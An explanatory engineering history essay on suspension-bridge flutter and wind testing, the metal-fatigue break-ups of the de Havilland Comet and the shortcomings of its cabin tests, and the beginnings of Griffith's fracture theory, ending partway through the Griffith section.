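Longer suspension bridges are more prone to wing-like flutter because their cables supply more of their stiffness and their bending and twisting frequencies are closer together. For very long spans, engineers had proposed by 1981 splitting the deck lengthwise into two boxes with an open slot between them. The slot lets air move between the upper and lower surfaces, which evens out the pressure and weakens the forces that drive flutter. China's Xihoumen Bridge, opened in 2009, has a slotted deck. So does Turkey's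 1915 Çanakkale Bridge, whose 2,023-metre main span became the longest of any suspension bridge in 2022.

Wind-tunnel testing is now normal for long, flexible bridges. WSDOT states that the US government requires a wind-tunnel test of a three-dimensional model for every bridge built with federal money. That is surely too broad, because short, stiff road bridges are at little risk of flutter. But the Federal Highway Administration report already described leaving wind-tunnel studies out of the design of a long, flexible bridge as a "huge oversight".

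### The Humen Bridge in 2020

On 5 May 2020, the deck of the Humen Bridge in southern China began to rise and fall in visible waves, and the authorities closed the bridge to traffic. The bridge, which has a streamlined box deck and a main span of 888 metres, had been open since 1997. Workers had placed a row of water-filled plastic barriers along the deck during maintenance. Investigators concluded that the barriers had changed the airflow enough for vortex shedding to shake the deck. The bridge reopened ten days later.

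This vibration was a different problem from the twisting that destroyed Tacoma, and less dangerous because it normally limits itself. According to the Federal Highway Administration report, it is annoying rather than potentially catastrophic, though it can cause fatigue. The report adds that it can affect even bridges with no tendency to flutter, and that it may be slightly harder to prevent. Denmark's Great Belt Bridge needed guide vanes under its box deck in 1998 to control it.

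At Humen, temporary barriers alone gave the deck a shape that its earlier tests did not cover. The structure itself was unchanged, and the winds were no stronger than those the bridge had already met. Its years of safe service before 2020 were evidence only about the deck without the barriers.

### Limits of models and computers

Wind tunnels reproduce some properties of a real bridge poorly, including the Reynolds number, which compares the inertia of the moving air with its viscosity and affects where the flow separates from a surface. In 1976, Scanlan approximated this number for air as 6,400 times the wind speed in feet per second times the width in feet. For the 100-foot deck and its 2-foot model described earlier, this gives about 91 million for the bridge and 360,000 for the model, so the bridge's number is about 250 times larger.

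Engineers usually assume that this matters little for decks with sharp edges, because the air separates at the edges at any scale. In 2002 Scanlan called this assumption mostly unverified and wanted more research on it. It is also harder to rely on for smooth, rounded decks. Laboratories also struggle to produce turbulence with gusts large enough for the scale of a section model. On a full bridge, gusts can spread energy among several kinds of motion, so flutter may set in gradually rather than at a single, well-defined speed, as it does in smooth air.

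Computer simulation avoids some of these problems by calculating the flow around the deck, and engineers can use it to estimate flutter derivatives without a wind tunnel. But the smallest swirls are too fine to calculate at full scale, so the programs approximate them. Researchers also train machine-learning models on test and simulation results. These models can estimate the coefficients for a new shape almost instantly, so a designer can compare many shapes before testing a few. They are most reliable for shapes similar to those in their training data. A model trained only on clean box decks, for instance, would have had little basis for predicting the effect of the Humen barriers. Much of the research, including the 2025 work on *Griffin Plots* and on skew winds, still starts from physical measurements.

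### The Messina Strait project

The planned suspension bridge between Sicily and mainland Italy would have a main span of 3,300 metres, 63 per cent longer than that of the Çanakkale Bridge. Its deck would consist of three separate boxes with open gaps between them. The middle box would carry trains, and the outer two would carry road traffic.

For the motion with two half-waves, the cables alone give a frequency of √(g/8f) cycles per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and f is the sag. A sag of 300 metres, or one-eleventh of the span, gives just under 4 cycles a minute, about half the figure for the first Tacoma bridge. On such a long span, even a stiff deck adds little to this frequency. The designers therefore depend heavily on the shape of the deck to keep the critical wind speed high. They can test that shape in a wind tunnel, but they can't compare the results with an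 existing bridge of similar length because there isn't one.

Construction had not begun by late 2026, and the remaining obstacles were administrative. Italy's Court of Auditors had refused to approve the government's August 2025 resolution on the project. By December 2025, the government had to restart the process almost from the beginning, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025). In August 2026, the national public works council unanimously cleared the project for its next stage, executive design, according to Comunicalo's *Mit, dal Consiglio Lavori pubblici ok alla progettazione esecutiva del Ponte* (2026).

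On 13 November the infrastructure minister, Matteo Salvini, postponed the planned start of work from the end of 2026 to early 2027. Even this date depends on approvals, according to Italpress' *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini "Se tutto verrà vidimato i lavori cominceranno* (2026). Sicilianews24's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Salvini rinvia ancora i cantieri* (2026) reports that the €13.5 billion project still needed a new resolution from the government's economic planning committee, which had not scheduled a meeting, and then another review by the Court of Auditors. The project company had planned to open the bridge in 2034, after about seven and a half years of construction, but has not published a new timetable since the delay.

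## What broke the Comets apart?

The Tacoma Narrows deck moved in public view for months before it fell, but the Comet that broke up near Elba gave no such warning. It left Rome at 9:31 and was climbing in good weather at about 9:51 when a message from its crew to another BOAC aircraft stopped in mid-sentence. Investigators traced the break-up to a crack in the cabin roof that had grown gradually during ordinary flights.

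### A thin skin under high pressure

De Havilland began designing the Comet in September 1946. Jet engines would make it fast, but it could carry a profitable load over a useful distance only if it cruised above 35,000 feet and had a very light structure. Other airliners already had pressurised cabins, but the Comet flew faster and higher, with a larger pressure difference across a skin less than a millimetre thick. At 40,000 feet, the cabin was kept at the pressure normally found at 8,000 feet. The skin stretched on each climb and relaxed on each descent, and the designers expected about 10,000 of these cycles in ten years.

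The cabin was roughly a cylinder. If it were split lengthwise into two halves, the air inside would push them apart with a force of 2pR on each inch of length. Two edges of skin, with a combined thickness of 2t, have to hold them together. The stress around the circumference, called the hoop stress, is therefore

pR/t

- p is the pressure difference between the cabin and the outside air.
- R is the radius of the cabin.
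- t is the thickness of the skin.

Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, give the diameter as 10 feet 3 inches, so R is 61.5 inches. The skin was 0.028 inches thick over most of the cabin and 0.036 inches along the sides, where the windows were. With p at 8.25 psi, the hoop stress is 8.25 × 61.5 ÷ 0.028, or about 18,100 psi, and about 14,100 psi along the sides. These values look comfortable beside the metal's strength of about 65,000 psi. (They are slightly too high, because the formula ignores the frames and stringers that stiffened the skin.)

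But the formula also ignores the openings. Investigators later estimated the stress at the edge of the skin near the corner of a window at 43,000 psi, three times the average for the sides and two-thirds of the metal's strength.

### What engineers looked for after Elba

The day after the Elba accident, BOAC called a meeting that set up a committee under Charles Abell, the airline's deputy operations director for engineering. The committee also included members from de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which set the airworthiness requirements. It listed flutter, gusts, faulty controls, metal fatigue, sudden loss of cabin pressure and engine fire as possible causes, and considered fire the most likely.

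When the committee members considered fatigue, they thought mainly of the wing. A prototype's wing had recently cracked in a test after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours, and Abell later explained that gusts load a wing much more often than pressurisation loads a cabin. De Havilland's own test, in which a section of cabin had survived 18,000 pressurisations, also reassured its engineers. When the committee considered loss of pressure, it worried about the window panels rather than the metal around them.

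Kobayashi and Terada's *Mid-air Explosion of Comet I over the Mediterranean Sea* says that engineers reinforced 60 structural items. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report gives no total but describes a large number of modifications. These included steel plates to contain broken turbine blades, although no blade in that type of engine had ever failed. None of the changes dealt with fatigue in the cabin. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that they covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested".

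Most of the cabin was still on the seabed when flights resumed on 23 March 1954. *Comet Flights Resume* (The Press, 1954) reported that a Comet left London for Johannesburg that day with 36 passengers. Sixteen days later, a second Comet broke up near Naples, after receiving the special checks and modifications. The court of inquiry blamed nobody for the decision to resume, because airlines and regulators did not normally ground a whole type after one unexplained accident. But the committee had based its list of repairs on failures its members already thought plausible, so even a very long list gave little protection against one they had dismissed.

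### The aircraft in the water tank

The government then asked Arnold Hall, director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment at Farnborough, to investigate both accidents. The two Comets had broken up at similar points in their climbs, and the modifications seemed to rule out many other explanations. On 18 April, ten days after the Naples accident, Hall decided to test a complete cabin under repeated pressure.

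The investigators used G-ALYU, a Comet that had made 1,230 pressurised flights. They put its fuselage in a tank 112 feet long, with the wings passing through seals in the sides, and filled both the tank and the cabin with water. They then pumped more water into the cabin to raise the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a burst would do limited damage and leave the evidence intact, whereas a burst under air pressure would be equivalent to a 500-pound bomb. Jacks bent the wings to imitate gusts. According to a Farnborough statement kept by Learning on Screen, each simulated flight took five minutes and represented three hours in the air.

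The cabin split open after about 1,830 simulated flights, which brought its total, real and simulated, to roughly 3,060 (3,057 according to the captions of the official photographs). It failed during a proof test, when the investigators raised the pressure above its working value to 11 psi. They did this every thousand flights or so. But algae in the water had already discoloured part of the broken edge, so the crack must have been open for several cycles before the cabin split. The court thought a few more flights at normal pressure would have had much the same result.

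The cabin failed at the forward escape hatch. The captions and drawing in the official report place the failure there, on the left side, while the main text places it at the corner of a cabin window. The difference is mostly one of wording, because the hatch contained a window, and elsewhere the report uses the phrase "first window (escape hatch)". Atkinson and colleagues also name a forward escape hatch, as did a newsreel of the inquiry, whose script Learning on Screen holds.

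The tank test showed that a Comet's cabin could fail from fatigue after a few thousand flights. The investigators needed the wreckage to show that this had happened off Elba.

### The piece of roof

By the end of August 1954, the Royal Navy and Italian fishermen had recovered about 70 per cent of the Elba aircraft. Investigators at Farnborough reassembled it and worked out the order in which it had broken. They found paint and scratches from the cabin wall across the wings, in a pattern that pieces of cabin could have made only while the wings were whole, so the cabin had burst first. The nose, the tail and the outer wings then broke away. Abell's committee had suspected a fire, and the middle of the wing did burn, but it caught fire as it fell, after the break-up.

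The engine damage supported this account. All four turbine shafts had bent in the same way, as if the wing had suddenly pitched nose-down while the engines were running normally. De Havilland's engine company reproduced the damage by swinging a running engine like a pendulum.

The investigators then reasoned that a bursting cabin would have thrown some pieces clear, and in July they moved the search back along the flight path towards Rome. In August an Italian boat trawled up a piece of the cabin roof from above the front of the wing. (The official diary shows more than a month between the new search and the find, although the FAA writes that it took only hours.) The piece had two openings for the aerials of the automatic direction finder, a radio navigation instrument. The split had run forwards and backwards along the top of the cabin from near the rear opening. Lengthwise is the most dangerous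 direction for a crack in a pressurised cylinder, because the hoop stress pulls its sides apart.

Experts found signs of fatigue at the edge of a bolt hole at one corner of the rear opening. The hole was countersunk, or widened towards the surface so that the bolt's head would lie flush with the skin. This leaves a sharp edge, which raises the stress further. The court thought the break had probably started there but could not be certain. The split also passed through a 0.2-inch crack at the opposite corner, made by accident when the aircraft was built. Workers had drilled a small hole at the end of this crack to stop it growing, which was normal practice, and nobody found fatigue there.

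The original flaw was probably only about a tenth of a millimetre in size, which was compatible with the manufacturing methods of the time. Withey (1997) estimated this in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I* using fracture mechanics, the theory of how cracks grow.

Two witnesses at the inquiry doubted that metal fatigue was the cause. Bruno Jablonsky, an engineer with long experience of wooden propellers, blamed the glue that held the stringers to the skin. The court rejected this, partly because G-ALYU's glue was still sound after 3,521 hours of airline service and the tank test. Walter Tye, the Air Registration Board's chief technical officer, had a better objection. If G-ALYU's 3,060 flights were a fair average, it was improbable that two other Comets would fail after only 1,290 and 900.

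But one test can't establish the average. P. B. Walker, who led Farnborough's structures department, also thought that 3,060 flights in the tank equalled about 2,500 in service, because the test left out engine vibration and the loads of take-off and landing. If the lives of highly stressed structures vary by 9 to 1, and 2,500 is near the middle of that range, the weakest would fail after about 830 flights. The two accidents would then be early but not incredible failures. Tye had no other explanation, and the fatigue in the roof was direct evidence that didn't depend on the average.

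### Naples and Calcutta

The case for cabin fatigue is weaker for the Naples crash. The height, the weather and the time since take-off were similar to those in the Elba crash, and the condition of the bodies was consistent with a burst cabin. But with almost no wreckage to examine, the court could not exclude other defects, such as fatigue in the wing. It concluded only that the same cause was "at least possible".

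The 1953 Calcutta accident is a separate case. The Comet broke up six minutes after take-off, killing all 43 people on board. An Indian court decided that either storm gusts or the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft had overstressed it, and the British inquiry found no sufficient reason to disagree. Before flights resumed in 1954, the government's Air Safety Board warned that it could not rule out a cause common to Calcutta and Elba. Kobayashi and Terada write that people now believe the cause was the same, but they give no evidence.

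The aircraft's height also counts against a simple pressure failure. It was climbing to 7,500 feet, where the outside air pressure is about 11.1 psi. Even if the cabin had still been at sea-level pressure, the difference would have been only about 3.6 psi, less than half the working value. A fatigue crack might have weakened the aircraft before the storm broke it, but nobody has shown that there was one.

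### How fast the cracks grew

In a later test, Atkinson and colleagues put another Comet, G-ALYR, in a tank and used an inverted periscope to watch cracks develop. They applied cabin pressure alone, with no loads on the wings, and repaired most openings before a crack could run. By the end, the cabin had been through 11,319 pressure cycles, including 747 from real flights, and cracks had appeared in the skin at nine windows and two escape hatches.

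The first crack was found after 5,248 cycles, when it was 0.2 inches long. Cracks typically grew by about an inch in 500 cycles at first, then faster. At about 6.5 inches, most were within a few cycles of running through the skin. Some became dangerous at much shorter lengths, and one at an escape hatch ran at only 2.75 inches. Another grew from 7.1 inches to about 12 feet in a single cycle.

Each crack had to cross one of the frames, the hoops that gave the cabin its shape. Most frames were bolted only to the stringers and had no effect on the cracks. Where rivets joined the skin directly to the frame, cracks slowed down, and one that ran into a rivet hole stopped for more than 1,800 cycles. This effect was accidental, as the Comet had no metal strips designed to stop a running crack.

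Inspectors would have had little time to find the damage. By the time a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90 per cent of its life had passed, and Atkinson and colleagues saw cracks that small only because they had removed the paint and knew where to look. The first crack began to run 794 cycles after it was discovered. In G-ALYU, which also had loads on its wings, cracks grew about four times as fast. At that rate, inspectors would have had about 200 flights' warning, or roughly three months at the Elba aircraft's average of two flights a day.

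### Were square windows to blame?

The Comets' passenger windows had rounded corners. They were 16.6 inches wide and 14 inches high, with a corner radius of 3 inches, so the curves took up 6 of the 14 inches on each upright side. The popular story is nevertheless that the Comets crashed because these windows were square, and the FAA's case history encourages it by blaming "squarish" windows whose corners were too abrupt for the stress to flow around. The Elba break-up began at an aerial opening in the roof, not at a passenger window.

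The shape of the openings did matter, as stresses at the corners were two to three times those elsewhere in the cabin. Tingle, in *Indisputable evidence*, remembers seeing cracks at the corners of window and hatch samples as a de Havilland apprentice in 1954. But round openings would not have removed the problem. A small round hole in a plate pulled one way triples the stress at its edge. In a pressurised cylinder, the stress at the edge is about 2.5 times the hoop stress, because the skin is also pulled lengthwise with half that stress. The hoop stress in the Comet's sides was 14,100 psi, so the edge of such a hole would have reached about 35,000 psi. Atkinson and colleagues obtained values from about 33,000 to 48,000 psi at the edges of G-ALYR's windows and hatches. The Comet's openings had reinforced edges, and the same reinforcement would have kept the stress at a round opening below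 35,000 psi. Even so, the skin was thin enough that any opening needed care.

All of G-ALYR's cracks started at countersunk rivet holes near the windows, not at the window edges, where the stress from the opening was highest. The stress at the outer row of holes was only about 20,000 psi, but Atkinson and colleagues thought a sharp-edged hole might triple it to around 60,000 psi. The Comet 2 had rounded windows, but its cracks still started at rivet holes in tests, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*. Punch riveting may also have contributed. In IMechE's *Learning from past mistakes*, Mike Bowden, a junior member of the Farnborough team, recalls later work showing that it started cracks more easily than riveting through drilled holes. That is a recollection, though, and the failure at Elba probably started at a bolt hole rather than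 a rivet hole.

G-ALYR also developed no fatigue cracks at its aerial openings in 11,319 cycles, although the Elba aircraft probably cracked there within 1,290. The missing flight loads may explain part of this difference, and a small manufacturing flaw in the Elba aircraft could explain more. The court therefore defined the fundamental cause more broadly than window shape. The stress around all the openings was too high for a long life, so an ordinary imperfection at a single hole could start a fatal crack. De Havilland's plan for later Comets accordingly included thicker skin as well as redesigned windows.

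## Why did testing not reveal the Comet's short fatigue life?

In September 1953, four months before the Elba accident, a test section of the Comet's cabin cracked after 18,000 pressurisations, well beyond the 10,000 flights that de Havilland expected an aircraft to make. The two Comets that broke up over the Mediterranean had made 1,290 and 900 flights. The test section was not like the cabins in service, mainly because de Havilland had already used it for strength tests.

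### The tests in order

British rules required a proof test at 1⅓ times the cabin's working pressure, P, and a design strength of 2P. De Havilland tested the Comet's cabin to 2P and designed it for 2½P, which was more than any country required. The company wanted a margin against the sudden failure of a window, door or hatch. It also believed that a cabin that survived 2P undamaged would not fail from fatigue at P, and the Air Registration Board agreed.

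| Date | Specimen | Loading |
|---|---|---|
| Before airline service | Panels about 3 feet square, each with a window | Nearly 20 psi (2.4P) without failure |
| Before airline service | Front section of the cabin, 26 feet long | About 30 loadings between P and 2P |
| Before airline service | The same front section | About 2,000 loadings slightly above P |
| July to September 1953 | The same front section | About 16,000 more loadings at P, until a crack started at a window corner |

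The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation report is inconsistent about the number of overloads. One passage gives about 30, while another gives two loadings to 2P and nearly 20 between P and 2P. De Havilland also tested a 24-foot centre section to 2P.

De Havilland applied the first 2,000 repeated loadings to show that the cabin was a sound pressure vessel, not to test it for fatigue, though the result also made the company's engineers more confident about fatigue. They began to consider cabin fatigue as a separate problem only around mid-1952, after the Comet had entered service. Robert Harper, the chief structural engineer, came across the problem on a government committee for military transport aircraft. In October 1952 a draft rule for those aircraft called for 10,000 loadings at 1¼P. In June 1953 the Air Registration Board proposed 15,000 for airliners, and explained that the extra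 quarter allowed for differences between cabins built to the same design.

De Havilland resumed testing its front section the next month, applying about as many loadings as the Board had proposed, but at P or only just above it. The lower pressure made the test much easier to pass. Withey (2019), in *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*, estimated from later tank tests that the growth rate of cracks in the Comet's skin rose with the fifth power of the stress. At 1¼P, a crack would therefore grow about three times as fast as at P. By this rough measure, the specimen that survived 18,000 loadings at P would have lasted only about 6,000 at 1¼P and failed the proposed test.

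### How overloading protected the specimen

The overloads to 2P probably made the front section last longer. An idealised example shows how. Suppose the metal at a window corner carries a stress of 45,000 pounds per square inch when the cabin is at P, and yields at 60,000, after which it stretches without carrying more stress.

1. The pressure rises to 2P. If the corner stayed elastic, its stress would reach 90. Instead it stops at 60 and the metal stretches permanently.
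2. The pressure returns to zero. The skin around the corner is still elastic and springs back to its original size, but the stretched metal is now slightly too large for its place, so the skin squeezes it. The stress at the corner falls by the full 90, from 60 to −30. The minus sign means compression.
3. On each later flight the pressure rises to P and adds 45, so the stress goes from −30 to +15.

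| Highest earlier pressure | Stress at zero pressure | Stress at P | Range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 1⅓P | 0 | 45 | 45 | 22.5 |
| 2P | −30 | 15 | 45 | −7.5 |

The stress range is the same in every row, but the mean stress falls from 22.5 to −7.5 after the overload to 2P. Fatigue cracks grow when tension pulls their faces apart. Before the overload, the corner is in tension whenever the cabin is pressurised. Afterwards, it is in tension only during the last third of the rise to P, so cracks start later and grow more slowly.

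A proof test to 1⅓P has no such effect in this example, because it takes the corner exactly to 60. That matters because G-ALYU, the Comet that failed in the Farnborough tank, had never been pressurised above 1⅓P.

The real alloy probably did not behave so simply. According to the specification that Atkinson and colleagues reproduce, it could begin to stretch permanently at about 45,000 psi. If the stress at the window edge was 43,000 psi, as Farnborough estimated, later stress cycles would range from −41,000 to +2,000 psi after an overload to 2P, and from −12,000 to +31,000 psi after a proof test to 1⅓P. Aircraft in service may therefore have had some protection too, but much less than the test section.

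The FAA describes the effect as cold-working, a change in the metal itself, while the court's technical assessors described it as a change in how the stress was distributed. Stretching does harden the metal a little, but the compression it leaves at the corner is enough to explain a longer life. Withey suggests that the overloads may also have stretched the metal around any small existing cracks and made them less damaging.

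The assessors had no doubt that overloading explained at least part of the difference between the 18,000 cycles of de Havilland's front test section and the 3,060 of G-ALYU, though they conceded that this could not be proved directly. The lack of flight loads on the front section explains another part. G-ALYR, also tested in the tank without flight loads, first failed after about twice as many cycles as G-ALYU. If the missing flight loads account for a factor of two, a factor of about three is left for the overloads, other differences in the specimen, and chance.

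### Why a strong cabin could still crack early

De Havilland's engineers calculated that the stress near the window corners averaged 28,000 psi over a width of 2 or 3 inches, less than half the alloy's strength. They expected the cabin to hold twice its working pressure (2P) with a margin, and it did. They did not try to calculate the peak stress at the window's edge, because they didn't trust the available methods and preferred to test.

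De Havilland at first also rejected Farnborough's estimate that the stress at the window corner was 43,000 psi at the working pressure, P. The company argued that the stress in its own test to 2P would then have been 86,000 psi, about 30 per cent more than the metal could bear, yet the cabin had not broken. The assessors replied that the metal at the corner had yielded and passed some of its load to the surrounding skin, so its stress never reached 86,000 psi.

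The same yielding explains why the static test revealed so little about fatigue. When the load is applied once, a small overstressed area can yield slightly and pass some of its load to the surrounding metal, so the cabin's strength depends mostly on the average stress. At the working pressure the corner doesn't yield and takes the full peak stress on every flight, so a crack can start there even if the average stress is low. Two cabins with the same average stress could therefore perform equally well at 2P but have very different fatigue lives.

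The belief that a test to 2P protected against fatigue would have been more reasonable for a plain steel part. The safe stress level for many steels is about half their breaking strength, so a part that survives double its working load is at or below that level in normal use. This reasoning did not fit the Comet's cabin, which had an aluminium alloy skin and many windows and rivet holes.

The proof tests on aircraft in service gave similar false assurance. The Elba Comet held 11 psi on 11 November 1953, after a repair to its passenger door. It broke up two months later, after roughly 170 more flights. The Naples Comet passed the same test on 15 February 1954 and was lost on 8 April. Each test showed that the cabin had no crack yet long enough to burst it, but not how soon a crack might grow to that length.

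### Differences between the specimen and the aircraft

The front section was only part of a cabin, so de Havilland had to close its open end with a stiff bulkhead. This bulkhead was close to the windows of most interest and could have changed the stress around them. The section also had fewer windows than the real cabin. The small window panels also differed from the real cabin, because the engineers mounted them on a rigid steel box rather than in a flexible fuselage. The assessors could not tell whether these differences made the specimens stronger or weaker.

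More strain gauges, which measure how much a surface stretches, would have helped. Engineers were already using them. In *Stress Distribution near a Rectangular Cut-out in a Reinforced Circular Cylinder*, Henson (1952) used them at Britain's College of Aeronautics on a cylinder more than 15 feet long, though under shear and twisting loads rather than internal pressure. But an engineer has to choose where to put the gauges, and a cabin has many possible weak points. Farnborough's investigators did not fit any near G-ALYU's windows until after the cabin had failed, partly because covering every likely place would have taken so long.

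Gauges on the outside would also have missed part of the stress. Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2016), in *Milestone Case Histories in Aircraft Structural Integrity*, cite a 1987 analysis by the engineer Tom Swift, who pointed out that the skin near the openings also bent, significantly raising the stress on its inner surface. Designers of the time would not have included this bending in their calculations. A test of a complete cabin included it even if nobody had thought of it.

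### One specimen

Testing even a perfect copy of the cabin would have given only one fatigue life, and fatigue life varies between cabins because sheet thickness and rivet-hole quality vary slightly. These small differences have large effects. If the rate of crack growth follows the fifth power of stress, 10 per cent more stress makes a crack grow about 60 per cent faster.

The weakest cabin would have failed after about 6,000 flights if de Havilland's specimen was near the middle of the court's 9-to-1 range of fatigue lives, and after about 2,000 if the specimen was the strongest. De Havilland therefore had no good reason to expect every Comet to reach 10,000 flights, even if its test had no other faults.

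But scatter alone does not explain the accidents well. The specimen's 18,000 loadings were 20 times the Naples aircraft's 900 flights, and the ratio is still 14 to 1 if Naples, where the cause is uncertain, is left out. The specimen seems more likely to have differed in kind from the aircraft than to have been just a lucky example.

In July 1953 the margin looked enormous, because no Comet had made more than about 800 flights and the test result of 18,000 was more than 20 times that. Harper told the inquiry that he had known overloading might lengthen the specimen's life, but had thought the result covered the fleet so amply that it didn't matter. But separate errors multiply. Using the rough figures above, factors of two for missing flight loads, three for overloading and the other differences, and three for a weaker than average aircraft multiply to 18, which reduces 18,000 flights to 1,000.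 Nobody had those figures in 1953, or any evidence that the factors were small.

### What engineers already knew about fatigue

Wöhler's tests on railway axles in the 1850s and 1860s had shown that the range of stress largely determines how long a part lasts, and that a higher mean stress reduces the range a part can bear. By 1900 engineers had formulas for this effect. So they already knew the principle by which the overloads protected the specimen, though its importance for a cabin test was less obvious.

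Fatigue was known in aviation before the Comet. A crack in a hollow propeller shaft delayed the Wright brothers' first powered flight, according to Roper in *Aerospace Testing International*. Wanhill and colleagues write that designers of the 1930s gave airframe fatigue little or no thought and concentrated on static strength. In the following years, manufacturers adopted stronger alloys whose fatigue resistance had not improved to match, so higher working stresses increased the risk of cracking.

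In 1945 a Stinson airliner lost a wing over Australia because of a fatigue crack, and ten people died. In 1948 a Martin 2-0-2 crashed in Minnesota for a similar reason, killing 37. In October 1951 fatigue in the wing structure brought down a de Havilland Dove in Western Australia, killing seven. De Havilland therefore had direct experience of fatigue before the Comet carried fare-paying passengers.

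Warnings also appeared in Britain. In 1947 Alfred Pugsley, who had led structural work at Farnborough during the war, published a paper on aircraft structures under repeated loads. The following year Nevil Shute, a novelist and former aircraft engineer, published *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that an airliner will crash from metal fatigue. The Crown's lawyer opened the Comet inquiry by citing the novel, according to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*.

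The airworthiness rules also covered fatigue. A general British requirement dated January 1948, which the FAA quotes, was that the probability of disastrous fatigue failure under repeated loads be "extremely remote". The FAA thinks the accidents could be attributed to non-compliance with this requirement. That judgement is fair only in hindsight, because the Air Registration Board accepted a static test to 2P as sufficient evidence for a cabin.

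By 1951 designers had accepted that wings needed repeated loading tests, and de Havilland tested the Comet's wing in close co-operation with Farnborough. Designers didn't extend the idea to cabins, which pressurisation loads only once per flight. Ten thousand loadings seemed few to engineers used to parts that had to last for millions. The assessors noted that failures at high stress after only a few thousand cycles were comparatively rare and their symptoms less familiar.

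Cabin designers therefore lacked numbers more than theory. They didn't know the stress at the cabin's most highly stressed point or how many cycles the cabin could withstand there.

### Did de Havilland follow good practice?

The court found no negligence. It concluded that de Havilland had followed what was then considered good engineering practice, and that nobody could blame the company for using few strain gauges or for trusting the static test. It also thought Harper's judgement of the 1953 result reasonable "in the then state of knowledge".

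The court relied heavily on its three well-qualified assessors, one of whom, W. J. Duncan, had co-written the British study of wing flutter published in 1928. The assessors had to settle a sharp disagreement between de Havilland and Farnborough over the stress calculations, although the disagreement narrowed during the hearings. They said it was misleading to compare the 28,000 and 43,000 psi figures directly, because the first was an average over a region and the second was an estimate for a single point.

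Other manufacturers' practice supports the finding. The US Air Force accepted Boeing's B-47 bomber for service in 1950 on the basis of a static test. In early 1958, four years after the Comet accidents, fatigue destroyed four B-47s within a month, two of them after fewer than 1,300 flying hours, according to Wanhill and colleagues. Walker, the head of Farnborough's structures department, also wrote in *Pressure-cabin Fatigue* (1956) that cabin life could be more critical than people had generally supposed.

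But this evidence shows only that de Havilland met the standard of its time, and that standard was poor. The aircraft industry had helped to set it, since manufacturers held four of the Air Registration Board's eighteen seats. The court acknowledged part of the problem when it said designers could make wider use of existing methods for calculating cabin stress.

Engineers were still arguing about the case decades later. Alec Collins wrote of the design team's apparent "inability to design a simple pressure vessel". A letter in reply, published as IMechE's *Testing the Comet*, calls this unfair because the company tested the cabin beyond the rules of the day, while those rules were changing. Bozovic, in *Remembering the Comet*, also stresses that de Havilland exceeded every country's requirements. Collins's criticism is misplaced, since the cabin had plenty of static strength. But exceeding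 the requirements is a weak defence, because the extra test pressure made the later fatigue test misleading.

The FAA more reasonably criticises only the decision to use the same fuselage for the fatigue test, which it calls the "significant misstep". It sees nothing wrong with the test to 2P. Harper's evidence makes the decision harder to excuse, because he knew of the effect but had no measurement of its size, and a fresh section would have removed the doubt.

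Withey defends the company, arguing that the combined effect of high skin stress and small manufacturing defects was beyond the science of the early 1950s. Using a crack-growth formula from 1963, Withey calculated a life of 1,272 flights for the Elba aircraft, close to the actual 1,290. De Havilland could not have made that calculation, but it could have found the danger by testing a complete, unused cabin. The 1,830 simulated flights that broke G-ALYU took only about 150 hours of running time, at five minutes each.

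### The rule of 1956

Before the inquiry ended, the Air Registration Board had decided to require tank tests of complete cabins. It wanted manufacturers to provide at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests. The Press reported that an expert witness went further and advised testing about six identical specimens of each part where fatigue might occur, as well as sacrificing a whole aircraft.

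The revised British rule, which took effect on 1 July 1956, required a repeated loading test on a complete pressure cabin "which has not been used ...". De Havilland's front section would have met neither condition. Testing a single cabin still could not show how much fatigue life varied between cabins, so engineers had to allow for that scatter by other means, such as raising the test pressure, as the Board had proposed in 1953, or approving only a fraction of the life that the test cabin achieved.

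## Why did Griffith's 1921 theory of fracture take decades to reach practice?

De Havilland's engineers could estimate the pressure at which an undamaged cabin would burst, but they had no accepted way to estimate it for a cracked one. A. A. Griffith had published the basis for such a calculation more than thirty years before the Comet accidents, while working at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, which later investigated the accidents. Engineers who built in metal made little use of his work until the 1950s.

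### The problem of the sharp crack

In 1913 C. E. Inglis calculated the stress around an elliptical hole in a plate under tension. If the hole lies across the direction of the pull, the stress is highest at its two ends. DoITPoMS's *Inglis and the crack tip stress idea* gives the result as

σmax = σ(1 + 2a/b)

where σ is the stress far from the hole, a is half the hole's length and b is half its width. For a round hole, a equals b, which gives the familiar factor of three. For a hole ten times as long as it is wide, the stress is 21 times σ. A perfectly sharp crack has no width, so the formula gives an infinite stress at its tip under any load, and the plate should break at the slightest pull. Real plates with cracks in them carry loads without breaking.

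According to Erdogan's *Fracture mechanics* (2000), K. Wieghardt had met the same paradox in 1907. Wieghardt suggested that a material breaks when the total force over a small section becomes too large, rather than the stress at a single point. In *The past, present, and future of fracture mechanics* (2002), Cotterell thinks this came very close to the modern theory, but hardly anyone knew of Wieghardt's article until researchers rediscovered it in the 1990s.

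Griffith was studying metal fatigue in *The Phenomena of Rupture and Flow in Solids* (1920, dated 1921 by many later writers), and set out to learn how much scratches from filing or grinding weaken machine parts under repeated loads. In Inglis's formula, the stress at a scratch depends on its shape and not its size, so a scratch one ten-thousandth of an inch deep should weaken a shaft as much as a groove of the same shape a hundred times deeper. Typical scratches should have raised the stress between two and six times, but in most published tests they reduced a part's strength by less than 20 per cent, and smaller scratches did less harm.

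Either the calculated stresses were wrong, or the rule that a part breaks when its highest stress reaches a fixed value was wrong. Griffith tested the stresses by scratching a long, soft iron wire in a spiral and pulling it. The scratches made the wire twist, and above a certain load some of the twist remained afterwards, which meant that the metal in the scratches had yielded. This happened at a quarter to a third of the load at which the whole wire yielded, so the scratches had raised the stress three or four times. That agreed with the calculation, so the mistake was in the rule.

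### Griffith's energy balance

Griffith replaced that rule with one about energy. A stretched plate stores elastic energy, as a spring does. When a crack opens, the material on either side of it relaxes and releases some of this energy. But pulling molecules apart to create new surface takes energy. A crack can spread only if lengthening it releases at least as much energy as the new surface requires.

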